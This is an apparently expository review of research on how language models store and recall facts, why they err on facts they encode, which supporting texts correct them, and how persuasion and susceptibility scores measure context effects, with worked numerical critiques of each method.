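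A fact's popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. Limited storage, the usual explanation for errors on rare facts in earlier work, seems to be much less of a problem for these models, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

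The direction of the question also mattered. A model that learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is, a problem called the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reverse questions. With multiple-choice options this disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reverse questions. So the models could often recognise an answer in the reverse direction that they couldn't produce, although weaker wrong options might also have made the reverse multiple-choice questions easier.

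### Does thinking retrieve facts or guess them?

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't directly know. It helped most on the kinds of questions that models had the most trouble recalling answers to. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

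These are simple facts that need no chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Thinking may make the replies more varied, which gives the correct answer more chances to appear. The model might instead work the answer out from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Or thinking may produce related details that help the model recall the stored fact, much as the opening of the article does.

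To test the explanation from variety, Calderon and colleagues estimated how many questions a model would get right at least once in eight attempts, and how many it would get right almost every time. Take a question that it answered correctly in two of eight replies. The chance of at least one correct reply in another eight is about 90%, but the chance of seven or more is below one in a thousand. More varied replies should help a model reach the low bar without helping it reach the high one. That happened with the Gemma3 models from 4B to 27B, which became less consistent when a prompt told them to reason step by step. Six models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, improved at both bars, which greater variety can't explain. (KScope's chain-of-thought prompt may itself produce some of the conflict it finds.)

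The evidence that thinking retrieves a stored fact, rather than inferring it, is weaker. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model didn't encode, compared with 40% to 65% of those it did. But Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and those were probably the hardest in the set.

The recovery rate is probably also somewhat too high, because it is measured only on facts that have just failed a test. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will fall short in a batch of eight about two times in five. It would then pass a repeat run three times in five, even without thinking. Thinking also turned some known facts into unknown ones, and the recovery rate doesn't subtract these losses. The improvement in consistency across all questions is better evidence that thinking helps, because it doesn't depend on selecting failures first.

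### How much comes from the pass rules?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of another set, which is harder. Suppose a model passed every task independently with a probability of 0.9, so that ordinary questions were no harder than completing the article. It would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. These figures would look like a large recall problem, and they are not far from GPT-5's actual 95% and 62%.

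Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry on purpose. One successful reproduction is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, while someone who knows a fact should be able to answer however the question is phrased. Both criteria are reasonable, but the difference between the two percentages is not a reliable measure of the size of the recall problem.

Real tasks aren't independent. If a model always passed or failed all six tasks together, the two percentages would be equal. The results for the two directions indicate roughly where GPT-5 falls between these extremes. It passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would pass all four questions for 61% of these facts. If the two overlapped as much as possible, it would pass all four for 74%. It actually passed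 all four for 65%, which is fairly close to independence, so much of the gap comes from adding up separate failures in the two directions.

The encoding tasks ask for the bassist, never for the band, so the fairest comparison is with the direct questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct wordings for 17% of the facts it encoded, about half of the 35% it failed under the full rule. Its average failure rate on a single direct question is therefore between about 9% and 17%, which is still a real shortfall but much smaller than the headline figure.

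The same counting problem affects the comparison by popularity. If a model passed each task with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, again independently, the share of encoded facts would differ by 2 points and the share of known facts by 29. Yet rare facts would be at the same disadvantage on every task. A small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall are therefore not enough to show that recall is the problem with rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro can produce nearly 95% of the rare facts when given the article's opening, and that finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

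Several checks support the encoding figures. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so that every graded reply had to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Repeated resampling suggested that eight replies per task are enough to estimate each overall share to within about half a percentage point. The facts can't be easy to guess from the articles' openings, because Gemma3-1B had the same openings and encoded only 14% of the facts, although a larger model would guess better.

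None of these checks changes the rule of one pass out of two versus four out of four, and a stricter pass mark makes the rule's effect larger. The researchers also ran 104 tests for differences between the close and everyday wordings and found no significant differences. But those tests compare overall pass rates. Two wordings can have the same pass rate and fail on different facts, in which case requiring a pass on both would still lower the number of facts counted as known.

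The comparison between direct and reverse questions holds up best, because the same rule applies to both. It also held when the researchers included facts that the models didn't encode and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. The benefit of thinking, which they measured on identical questions, holds up too. For facts like these, a wrong answer from GPT-5 or Gemini-3 is poor evidence that the model never learned the fact. The stronger claim, that recall is the main bottleneck, depends on counting a fact as unknown after a single failed question. It may not extend beyond Wikipedia, since the researchers picked facts that models were likely to have stored.

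### Errors on facts the model had just answered correctly

In 2024, before WikiProfile, Simhi and colleagues made a similar distinction. They had each model answer a question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, and counted the fact as known if all six answers were correct and as missing if none were. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small by today's standards, on questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with three worked examples at the start of each prompt. All six answers were correct for about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of those from Natural Questions. Nearly all the other questions got no correct answers, and the researchers set aside the roughly 5% in between.

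The researchers used four kinds of prompt to produce errors on the known facts. Truthful prompts asked for accurate answers. Persona prompts asked for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. The Alice-Bob prompt, which contained deliberate typos, described a hard test that a weaker student, Bob, only needed to pass. The snowballing prompt began with three questions followed by wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

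The table gives the range across the three models and two question sets. The two right-hand columns break down the effect of adding the instruction to be factual and precise.

| Prompt | Known facts answered wrongly | Of these errors, corrected | Errors on missing facts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
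| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

In every combination of model, dataset and prompt, the instruction corrected far more errors on known facts than on missing ones. A second wording of the instruction also corrected more errors on known facts (8% to 26%) than on missing ones (0.6% to 3.4%). However, the wording affected how much the instruction helped. For Mistral under the snowballing prompt, the correction rate dropped from about 50% with the first wording to 17% with the second.

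The truthful prompts cast doubt on whether the models were responding to the instruction's meaning. These prompts already asked for factual and precise answers, in ten different wordings, and the models still got 4% to 12% of known facts wrong. Llama, for instance, changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Adding another sentence with nearly the same meaning then corrected up to a third of these errors. Perhaps any change to the prompt would have corrected some answers, and adding a neutral sentence instead would have tested this. The truthful prompts also had only one worked example, while the original test had three, and this difference may have caused some of the errors.

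The label for missing facts is also questionable. Simhi and colleagues applied it after six failures with a single prompt format, and some of those facts would probably have counted as encoded in WikiProfile. Gemma3-12B, a somewhat larger and newer model, encoded 64% of the WikiProfile facts but directly recalled only 24%. An instruction to be accurate contains nothing to help a model recall a fact that it encodes but can't directly recall, so an error that persists despite the instruction doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

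The errors also differed from model to model, which difficult questions alone can't explain. On questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.10 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 (no shared errors) to 1 (identical errors).

### Can internal states tell the two errors apart?

A model's internal states contain some information about which kind of error it is making. Simhi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to distinguish correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes were right 60% to 70% of the time under the snowballing prompt and around 50% under the others. When they only had to separate the two kinds of error, their accuracy was sometimes close to 80% under the snowballing prompt. That accuracy is well above chance but too low to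 decide, question by question, whether a model needs a search engine or just a better prompt.

Probes could also predict an error on a known fact from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it began to answer. This worked when the probes were trained on that model's own errors, but probes trained on a general collection of right and wrong answers did no better than chance.

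A 2025 follow-up by Simhi and colleagues used the same three models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones behave the same way. It replaced the snowballing prompt with ordinary requests for help, which human raters judged to be neutral. The models still got 4% to 11% of known facts wrong, so these errors don't require a misleading prompt. The researchers also tried activation steering on TriviaQA, shifting the models' internal values towards those that accompany correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of errors on missing ones. The difference is in the same direction as the one for instructions, but much smaller.

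### Later tests of the same distinction

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers asked it again in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt succeeded, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, they called it a confabulation when the model never expressed doubt, and uncertainty when it expressed doubt at some point. They then re-evaluated, on two models, 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, and found that corrections worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

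This agrees with the 2024 result, although the agreement partly follows from the definitions, because an error that goes away when someone rewords the question is easier to correct by changing the prompt. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings gave almost no extra information about the answer, so added hints don't explain the recoveries.

A more serious difficulty is that one correct answer is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion. For the typical semantic illusion, the Gemma model answered only 17% of the wordings correctly, and the Llama model 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, and in thirty attempts 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that extra attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. They recommend about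 ten wordings, which produce labels that agree well with those from the full set of 30. WikiProfile is stricter and counts a task only if most of the model's replies to it are correct.

Even so, trying another wording takes little effort, and few researchers do it before concluding that a model needs outside information. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences. About 15% of the papers concluded that external knowledge was necessary, and most of those had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would remove the error.

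*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem of lucky guesses by examining the probabilities behind a single answer, in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the model already gave the correct answer substantial probability in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and this share rose with model size. These cases differed from correct answers in how the model spread that probability over different ways of writing the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Röntgen" a probability of 0.20, "Wilhelm Röntgen" 0.16, "W. C. Röntgen" 0.14 and "Marie Curie" 0.30. At temperature 0 it answers Marie Curie, although it gives Röntgen a total of 0.50. Sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning, as KScope does for open questions, would put Röntgen ahead.

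## Which supporting texts correct a model, and why?

If a model divides its answers between Röntgen and Curie, a passage stating that Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in physics should lead it to answer Röntgen consistently. Xiao and colleagues measured how often such passages work. They classified every question twice, once from the model's unaided answers and once from its answers with supporting context, which is text that contains evidence for the correct answer. For the second classification, they told the models to base their answers on the text, again after brief reasoning and with the same three options. They used the same nine models and four datasets, which required roughly 15 million more answers.

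For HotpotQA, the models received only the supporting sentences from the relevant Wikipedia articles. For NQ they received Wikipedia pages, and for both medical datasets they received abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research articles. The medical texts probably leave more for a model to work out. The answer to a Hemonc question is that one cancer treatment is superior to another, inferior to it or no different, but an abstract may report survival figures without using any of those words.

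### Large gains on HotpotQA, small ones on Hemonc

The texts increased consistent correct knowledge for every model on every dataset, most on HotpotQA and least on Hemonc. The models had less consistent correct knowledge on the medical datasets both with and without the texts, even though their lower starting point left more room for improvement there.

The answer options may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options for HotpotQA and NQ, and these may not appear in the text. If a passage mentions Röntgen but neither Curie nor Einstein, a model can find the right option by matching words, without understanding the passage. Matching words doesn't work when the options are "superior", "inferior" and "no difference", or "yes", "no" and "maybe" as in PubMedQA. The open-ended test on HotpotQA fits this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the options, the supporting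 sentences still produced a large increase in consistent correct knowledge, but a smaller one than with options. Errors in grouping the free-form replies could also have made the increase smaller, though. A better test would use wrong options taken from the passage.

Some texts did harm, leaving Qwen-3B on PubMedQA and the Gemma models on NQ with more absent knowledge than they had without the text. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the texts confused the models into guessing, probably because the texts were long. But absent knowledge also covers refusals and other invalid replies, and a model might well decline to choose after reading an inconclusive abstract. Counting the invalid replies would show whether the models were guessing or failing to give a valid answer.

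On Hemonc, the average share of conflicting correct knowledge also rose slightly, which could be good or bad depending on what the model answered before. If the right answer is Röntgen, a model now split between Röntgen and Curie has improved if it used to always answer Curie, but has got worse if it used to always answer Röntgen. In at least one case, correct knowledge was very stable, as Gemma-9B stayed consistently correct on nearly 99% of the HotpotQA questions where it already was.

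The differences between large and small models, and between the three families, narrowed once the models had the texts. Some narrowing would occur even if the texts helped every model equally. Suppose one model has consistent correct knowledge on 60% of the questions and another on 80%, and the texts correct each model on half of its remaining questions. The shares become 80% and 90%, so the gap halves. The smaller gap still matters when choosing a model, because a good passage can make up for some of what a small model lacks.

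Some of the apparent corrections would have happened without a supporting text, because a model that only slightly favours the correct answer may be labelled "conflicting" in one run and "consistent correct" in the next. Running every question a second time without a text would show how many corrections to subtract.

A supporting text can help in two ways, and this experiment doesn't separate them. It may supply an answer that the model never stored, or it may contain details that help the model recall a stored answer, as the article openings did in WikiProfile. A control would remove the answer from the text and leave the rest in place. If the model still improved, the surrounding details would account for some of the benefit. The closest test that Xiao and colleagues ran used retrieved passages, and when these lacked the evidence, the models often refused or gave a wrong answer. Those passages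 could also be misleading, so the test doesn't show whether surrounding details help recall.

### Eleven features of a text and its question

To find out which texts succeed, Xiao and colleagues recorded eleven features for each question and its text.

| Group | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Context length | The amount of text |
| Difficulty | Readability | Words per sentence and syllables per word, combined by the Flesch-Kincaid formula |
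| Difficulty | Unique tokens | Different words, after reducing forms such as "treated" and "treats" to one |
| Relevance | Embedding similarity | Closeness in meaning between question and text |
| Relevance | ROUGE-2 recall, precision and F1 (three features) | Word pairs that question and text share |
| Familiarity | Perplexity of the question and of the text (two features) | How improbable the model finds the actual wording |
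| Familiarity | Entropy of the question and of the text (two features) | How uncertain the model is about what comes next |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Here, an OpenAI model computes the embeddings. Two texts about the same subject usually have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

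ROUGE-2 is cruder and counts pairs of neighbouring words. "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?" has seven such pairs, from "who received" to "in physics". In their slides, Xiao and colleagues pair this question with a 26-word sentence about Röntgen, which has 25 word pairs. Five of them also occur in the question ("the first", "first Nobel", "Nobel Prize", "Prize in" and "in physics"). If we take the question as the reference, recall is the share of its pairs that the text contains, and precision is the share of the text's pairs that come from the question. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

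$$R = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71 \qquad P = \frac{5}{25} = 0.20 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.31$$

None of these scores depends on whether the text contains the answer, so a sentence beginning "The first Nobel Prize in Physics was a gold medal" would have the same recall.

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, the uncertainty measure that Chen and colleagues applied to a model's replies. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model found each actual token about as improbable as one drawn from 20 equally likely tokens. Entropy, by contrast, doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, only on how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible ones. After "The capital of Poland is", a model will be nearly certain of "Warsaw", so entropy at that point is low. If the text continues with "London", that word raises the perplexity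 sharply. (The answer distributions discussed earlier also have an entropy, but that one describes the model's replies. The one here describes its predictions about text that is already in the prompt.)

Four of the eleven features depend on the model as well as the text, because each model assigns its own probabilities. Two of these, question perplexity and question entropy, describe only the question, so rewriting the supporting text can't change them.

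### From features to a ranking

Xiao and colleagues counted a text as successful if the model's status with the text was consistent correct. Success therefore includes both correcting a model that started from any other status and preserving the status of one that was already consistent correct. The label also doesn't measure how far a text shifts the answers. A text that moves a model from always answering Curie to an even split between Röntgen and Curie counts as a failure, while one that moves it from 46 against 42 answers to 60 against 20 counts as a success.

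They then tried to predict success from the features, separately for each combination of dataset, model and starting status. Four datasets, nine models and five statuses make 180 combinations. For each one with enough data, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of success $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{11}\beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, rescaled so that all the features are comparable, and $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 when success and failure are equally likely and increases with the probability of success. The researchers also used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding a multiple of $\sum_j \beta_j^2$ to the quantity that the regression minimises. This keeps the weights stable when several features carry much the same information.

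Next they needed to know how much each feature contributed to the predictions, and for this they used SHAP values, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a particular prediction and the average prediction. To compute it, one starts from the average, reveals the features one at a time and notes how far each of them moves the prediction. The order can affect the result, so one averages over all possible orders. For a logistic regression, if we measure predictions in log-odds and treat the features as independent, the result has a simple form:

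$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average value. Take a made-up regression in which the average prediction has log-odds of 1.0, a 73% chance of success. Length has a weight of $-0.8$ and embedding similarity a weight of 0.5. One text is 1.5 units longer than average and 1 unit more similar to its question, and is average in every other way. Length contributes $-0.8 \times 1.5 = -1.2$ and similarity contributes 0.5, which brings the log-odds to 0.3 and the chance of success down to 57%.

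To rank the features, Xiao and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each feature's contribution over all the questions in a combination, and noted the five features with the highest averages. For each starting status, they then counted how often each feature was in the top five across models and datasets, and highlighted those that were there in at least half of the cases.

Features from all three groups passed this mark. Context length and context entropy ranked high for every starting status. For the consistent wrong status, the frequencies were more even across features than for the other statuses.

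### Does length matter, and in which direction?

The ranking combines only the sizes of the contributions, so it doesn't show whether long texts are worse than short ones. In the made-up example, a weight of $+0.8$ would give length the same importance as $-0.8$, because the absolute value removes the sign. Length could help on one dataset and hurt on another and still be in the top five on both. The signs of the regression weights would show the direction for each combination.

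The features also overlap. Adding 25 irrelevant words to the sentence about Röntgen would leave recall at 0.71 but cut precision from 0.20 to 0.10 and increase the length and probably the number of unique words. A regression can attribute the same effect to any of these features, and L2 regularisation tends to split it among them. If two features were identical and their combined weight had to be $-0.8$, the penalty would be lowest with $-0.4$ on each, and each would look half as important as a single feature with the full weight. So the ranking may understate the importance of length, which overlaps with several other features, and a low-ranking feature isn't necessarily unimportant.

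The 50% mark is low, since a random ranking would put each of the eleven features in the top five about 45% of the time. Even with all 36 combinations of model and dataset available for a given status, each feature would have about a 35% chance of reaching the mark by luck, so around four of the eleven would reach it. Reaching it for a single status is therefore weak evidence. The evidence for length and entropy is stronger because they reached it for all five statuses. If the statuses were independent, a given feature would have only about a 1 in 190 chance of doing that by luck. They aren't fully independent, because the same models and datasets recur in each, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for both features.

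Another problem is how the researchers chose which regressions to keep. They left out combinations with fewer than 50 questions, or with fewer than ten successes or ten failures. They also discarded regressions whose Macro-F1 was no better than that of always predicting the more common outcome. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for predicting successes and for predicting failures. If 80% of the texts succeed, always predicting success gives F1 scores of 0.89 and 0, which average 0.44. Predicting success at random 80% of the time gives about 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.50. Random guessing in the right proportions beats this baseline however the outcomes are divided, so a regression can pass the test even if the features predict nothing. A regression that scored 0.70 would be much better evidence than one that scored 0.50, but both would count equally in the ranking.

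The discarded cases also weren't random, because settings where nearly every text succeeded, such as Gemma-9B on HotpotQA questions it already knew, had too few failures to learn from. The ranking therefore mostly describes settings where correct texts fail fairly often.

Even if length predicts failure, it may not cause it, since long abstracts may report complicated trials that would be hard to interpret at any length. But length could plausibly cause failures too. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes earlier findings that models make less use of information in the middle of a long input than at its ends, and shows that this also affects questions that require several pieces of information. The answer could easily be in the middle of the text in NQ, which uses a Wikipedia page, while its position should matter little in HotpotQA, where the text is only a handful of relevant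 sentences. The eleven features didn't include the answer's position, but moving the key sentence around within the same page would test this explanation directly.

### Are consistent wrong answers different?

Xiao and colleagues compared the feature rankings for the five statuses using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and $-1$ when one reverses the other. Five statuses give ten pairs, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. With only eleven features, a correlation has to be close to 0.8 to be significant.

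The researchers report similar rankings for three pairs of knowledge statuses: consistent correct and conflicting correct, consistent correct and absent, and conflicting correct and conflicting wrong. Correlations with the consistent wrong status were relatively low, so they conclude that correcting a firmly held false belief may require different features in the text. In their abstract, they say more strongly that the preferences "diverge sharply" when a model is consistently wrong.

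I would expect a low correlation here even if the same features mattered for every status.

 

Noise could explain both the flat frequencies for the consistent wrong status and the poor correlation between its ranking and the others. The regressions behind this ranking may well be noisier, because a strong model gives consistently wrong answers to few questions. On PubMedQA, which has 1,000 questions, a model is included only if it has this status on at least 5% of them. The ranking may therefore draw more heavily on weak models and hard datasets than the others do, which could partly explain why it differs from them. Comparing the statuses only on combinations of model and dataset that have usable regressions for all five would remove this imbalance.

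The researchers interpret the similarity between the consistent correct, conflicting correct and absent rankings as confirmation bias, since in all three cases the text agrees at least partly with what the model already answers. The first two rankings may be similar simply because their groups contain many of the same kind of question. When a model slightly prefers the correct answer to a question, that question can receive either label, depending on the sample.

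### Rewriting the texts

An experiment that changes the text is better evidence about causes than a ranking, and Xiao and colleagues ran one on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o. The feature analysis had included the first two models but not GPT-4o. The researchers compared the original texts with four altered versions:

- a plain summary, for which they simply asked GPT-4o to summarise the text
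- a constrained summary, for which they asked GPT-4o to shorten the text while keeping every fact, the important words of the question and a natural style
- the original text with a note about its source
- the constrained summary with the same note

Plain summaries lowered the success rate throughout. Constrained summaries raised it for every starting status except consistent wrong, for which the source note was more effective. Combining the note with the constrained summary kept the gains for the other four statuses and corrected more consistent wrong answers than the note alone. The combination raised the average success rate by 4.3 percentage points over the original texts.

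On Hemonc, both kinds of summary shortened the texts and reduced the number of unique words, but one helped and the other hurt. Shortening a text is evidently not enough to make it more effective. Both also increased the texts' perplexity and entropy, as measured by Llama-8B, although the constrained version was supposed to preserve them. Entropy was one of the two most consistent features in the ranking, so either higher entropy does little harm or other improvements outweighed it.

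The summaries differed in other ways that could explain the results. Plain summaries were harder to read and shared fewer word pairs with the question. More importantly, GPT-4o wrote them without being given the question, so it couldn't use the question to choose which facts to keep. If it left out the sentence with the answer, the summary was no longer a supporting text, and a lower success rate would be expected. For the constrained summaries, GPT-4o was given the question and instructed to leave nothing out.

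That makes the comparison a poor test of the feature analysis. Anyone summarising a text to help answer a question would want to see the question and keep the relevant facts, with or without SHAP values. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the question and the instruction to keep every fact in both cases, and add the constraints on wording and style in only one. It would also help to check how many of the plain summaries still contain the answer.

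GPT-4o wrote all the summaries and was also one of the three models tested on them. It could probably have answered many of the general questions without them, and because it was given the question when summarising, it may have made the relevant fact more prominent or explicit than in the original. The improvement in GPT-4o's own answers is therefore limited evidence that the method works for other models, and the evidence would be more convincing if a different model had written the summaries.

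### Source or instruction?

The note about the source named it and told the model to prefer the text to its own memory. For the medical datasets, the note also gave the article's title, journal and publication date and described the source as credible and peer-reviewed. For the general datasets, it gave the title of the Wikipedia article and described the page as verified. Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect on consistent wrong answers to the text's greater credibility, but the instruction explains it at least as well, because a model with a firm false belief should especially benefit from being told to disregard its memory.

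The title may also matter, because the title of a medical article can state the main result and the title of a Wikipedia page can be the answer to the question. In those cases the note adds evidence or repeats it in a prominent place, which would help even a model whose answers didn't depend on credibility.

A few more conditions would separate these effects. Researchers could give the model the instruction without the source, the source without the instruction, both, or neither, and leave out titles that reveal the answer. If the instruction alone produced most of the gain, describing a source as peer-reviewed would add little. They could also attach the same note to texts from unreliable sources, to see whether models respond to the quality of a source or just to the claim that it is good. Every text in this experiment supported the correct answer, so greater trust in the text could only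 help, but the same note could do harm if the text were false.

The average of 4.3 points also gives each status the same weight, however many questions fall into it, so the combination doesn't necessarily correct 4.3% of all questions. Suppose the gains were 1 point for consistent correct knowledge, 4 for conflicting correct, 4 for absent, 4.5 for conflicting wrong and 8 for consistent wrong, which averages 4.3. If 70% of the questions started as consistent correct, 10% as conflicting correct, 5% each as absent and conflicting wrong, and 10% as consistent wrong, the overall gain would be about 2.3 points. Some of that gain would come from keeping correct answers that the original text would have disturbed. The estimates are rough for rare statuses. If 50 of the PubMedQA questions start as consistent wrong, one question changes the success rate for that status by 2 points.

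The combined version did well for all five statuses, so a developer could use it on every question without first collecting a hundred answers to find out which status applies. Knowing the status would matter more if a treatment that helped one group harmed another, or if summarising each text with a second model, the step that takes the most compute, were worthwhile only for some questions. These results suggest that the summary could be skipped for consistent wrong answers, because the note without a summary already brought an improvement there and adds only a few lines to the prompt.

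All the models in these experiments date from 2024. Newer models that recall more facts unaided would leave fewer wrong answers for a text to correct, and the percentages would probably change. The feature analysis would also be harder to repeat on the same datasets, because more combinations would have too few failures for a regression. Harder questions, or texts whose evidence is harder to find, would make a more informative test.

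## How do you measure how far a text moves an answer?

Xiao and colleagues counted each text only as a success or a failure, but other researchers have tried to measure how far a text shifts a model's answers. Their scores measure different things, and two different ones are both called "persuasion score", so readers need to know the formula behind a number to interpret it.

### Counting the answers that flip

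The simplest method is to ask each question with and without the text and count how many answers change. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used this method to test nine models on multiple-choice questions. After three turns of misleading arguments on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. This measure is easy to understand and requires only the model's replies.

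Longpre and colleagues introduced a related measure, the memorisation ratio, in 2021 for cases where the text conflicts with what the model has memorised. It is the number of times the model keeps its original answer, divided by the number of times it either keeps that answer or adopts the one in the text. If a model keeps its answer 60 times, adopts the text's answer 30 times and says something else 10 times, the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67. The ratio excludes the last 10 cases, although the text changed those answers too.

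Counting how often a text flips the model's answer works badly near a tie. Suppose that, without the text, a model asked for a country's capital gives probability 0.80 to the right city, 0.05 to a false one named in the text, and 0.15 to all others combined. If the text changes these to (0.48, 0.47, 0.05), the right city is still the most probable, so the answer at temperature 0 doesn't change. If another text then changes them to (0.47, 0.48, 0.05), the answer flips, even though this text moved only one point of probability to the false capital and the first moved 42. Sampling the replies doesn't solve this, because two independent replies drawn from (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) differ at least a third of the time even if the text has no effect.

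A flip rate also doesn't show whether a model was using evidence or responding to irrelevant text. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measured how often language models used as judges changed their verdicts when given extra context. The judges that were sensitive to relevant context were also sensitive to irrelevant context. On one dataset, the added context raised GPT-OSS's performance by 0.09 and slightly lowered Qwen3's.

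### Comparing whole distributions

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score that takes in every possible answer. For a context $c$ and a question $q$, it is

$$\pi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

For each answer $a$, we divide its probability with the context by its baseline probability and take the natural logarithm. The score is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities with the context. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

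Suppose that a text naming a false capital moves the model from (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). If we take the distribution without the text as the baseline, the score is

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.80} + 0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx -0.21 + 2.41 - 0.05 \approx 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

Nearly all of the score comes from the false capital, whose probability rose 17-fold. The shift to a near tie at (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) scores 0.75 nats, though a flip count misses it. The one-percentage-point change that does flip the answer scores 0.0002 nats.

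Because the score depends on ratios, it is very sensitive to how unlikely an answer was at the start. If the false capital had begun at 0.005 instead of 0.05, with the difference going to the other capitals, the same final distribution would score 4.1 nats. The score would almost double, although the false capital would gain only 4.5 percentage points more. The score also depends on the direction of the change. A text that moved the model back from (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) to (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) would score 1.7. If one estimates the baseline from a hundred replies, as in KScope, and the false capital never appears among them, the formula divides by zero.

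A more basic limitation is that the score doesn't measure which answer the model moved toward. Suppose the text names the same false capital, but the model switches to a third capital instead and ends at (0.10, 0.05, 0.85). The score is still 1.3 nats, even though the named capital's probability hasn't increased.

### Susceptibility, and the choice of baseline

The persuasion score describes one context. To describe a question about an entity, such as a person or a country, Du and colleagues average it over many contexts, each weighted by its probability $p(c)$. They call the result the susceptibility score:

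$$\sigma(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\pi(c, q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C, q)$$

Here $H(A \mid q)$ is the entropy of the answer $A$ when the context $C$ in the prompt is unknown, and $H(A \mid C, q)$ is the average entropy when it is known. The difference is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much easier the model's answer is to predict once we know which text it was given.

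This equality holds only when the baseline $p(a \mid q)$ is the average answer distribution over all the contexts, as it is in the paper's formulas. That average can differ a good deal from the distribution with no context. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts. One is irrelevant and leaves the model at (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), and the other names the false capital and moves it to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Measured against that average, the false text scores 0.36 nats and the irrelevant one 0.41, so the text that changed nothing appears more persuasive. The susceptibility score is the average of these two scores, 0.38.

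Susceptibility therefore measures how much the answer varies from one context to another. If every context moved the model equally toward the same false capital, susceptibility would be 0, even though the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one every time. Averaging each context's divergence from the model's unaided answers would detect this. In the two-context example, that average is 1.07 nats, the sum of 0.38 for variation between contexts and 0.69 for the distance between the average distribution and the unaided one. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) uses a fixed baseline of this kind. It compares a model's probability of producing a feminine pronoun in a given setting with its probability in a baseline setting, and averages the divergence over many sentence templates.

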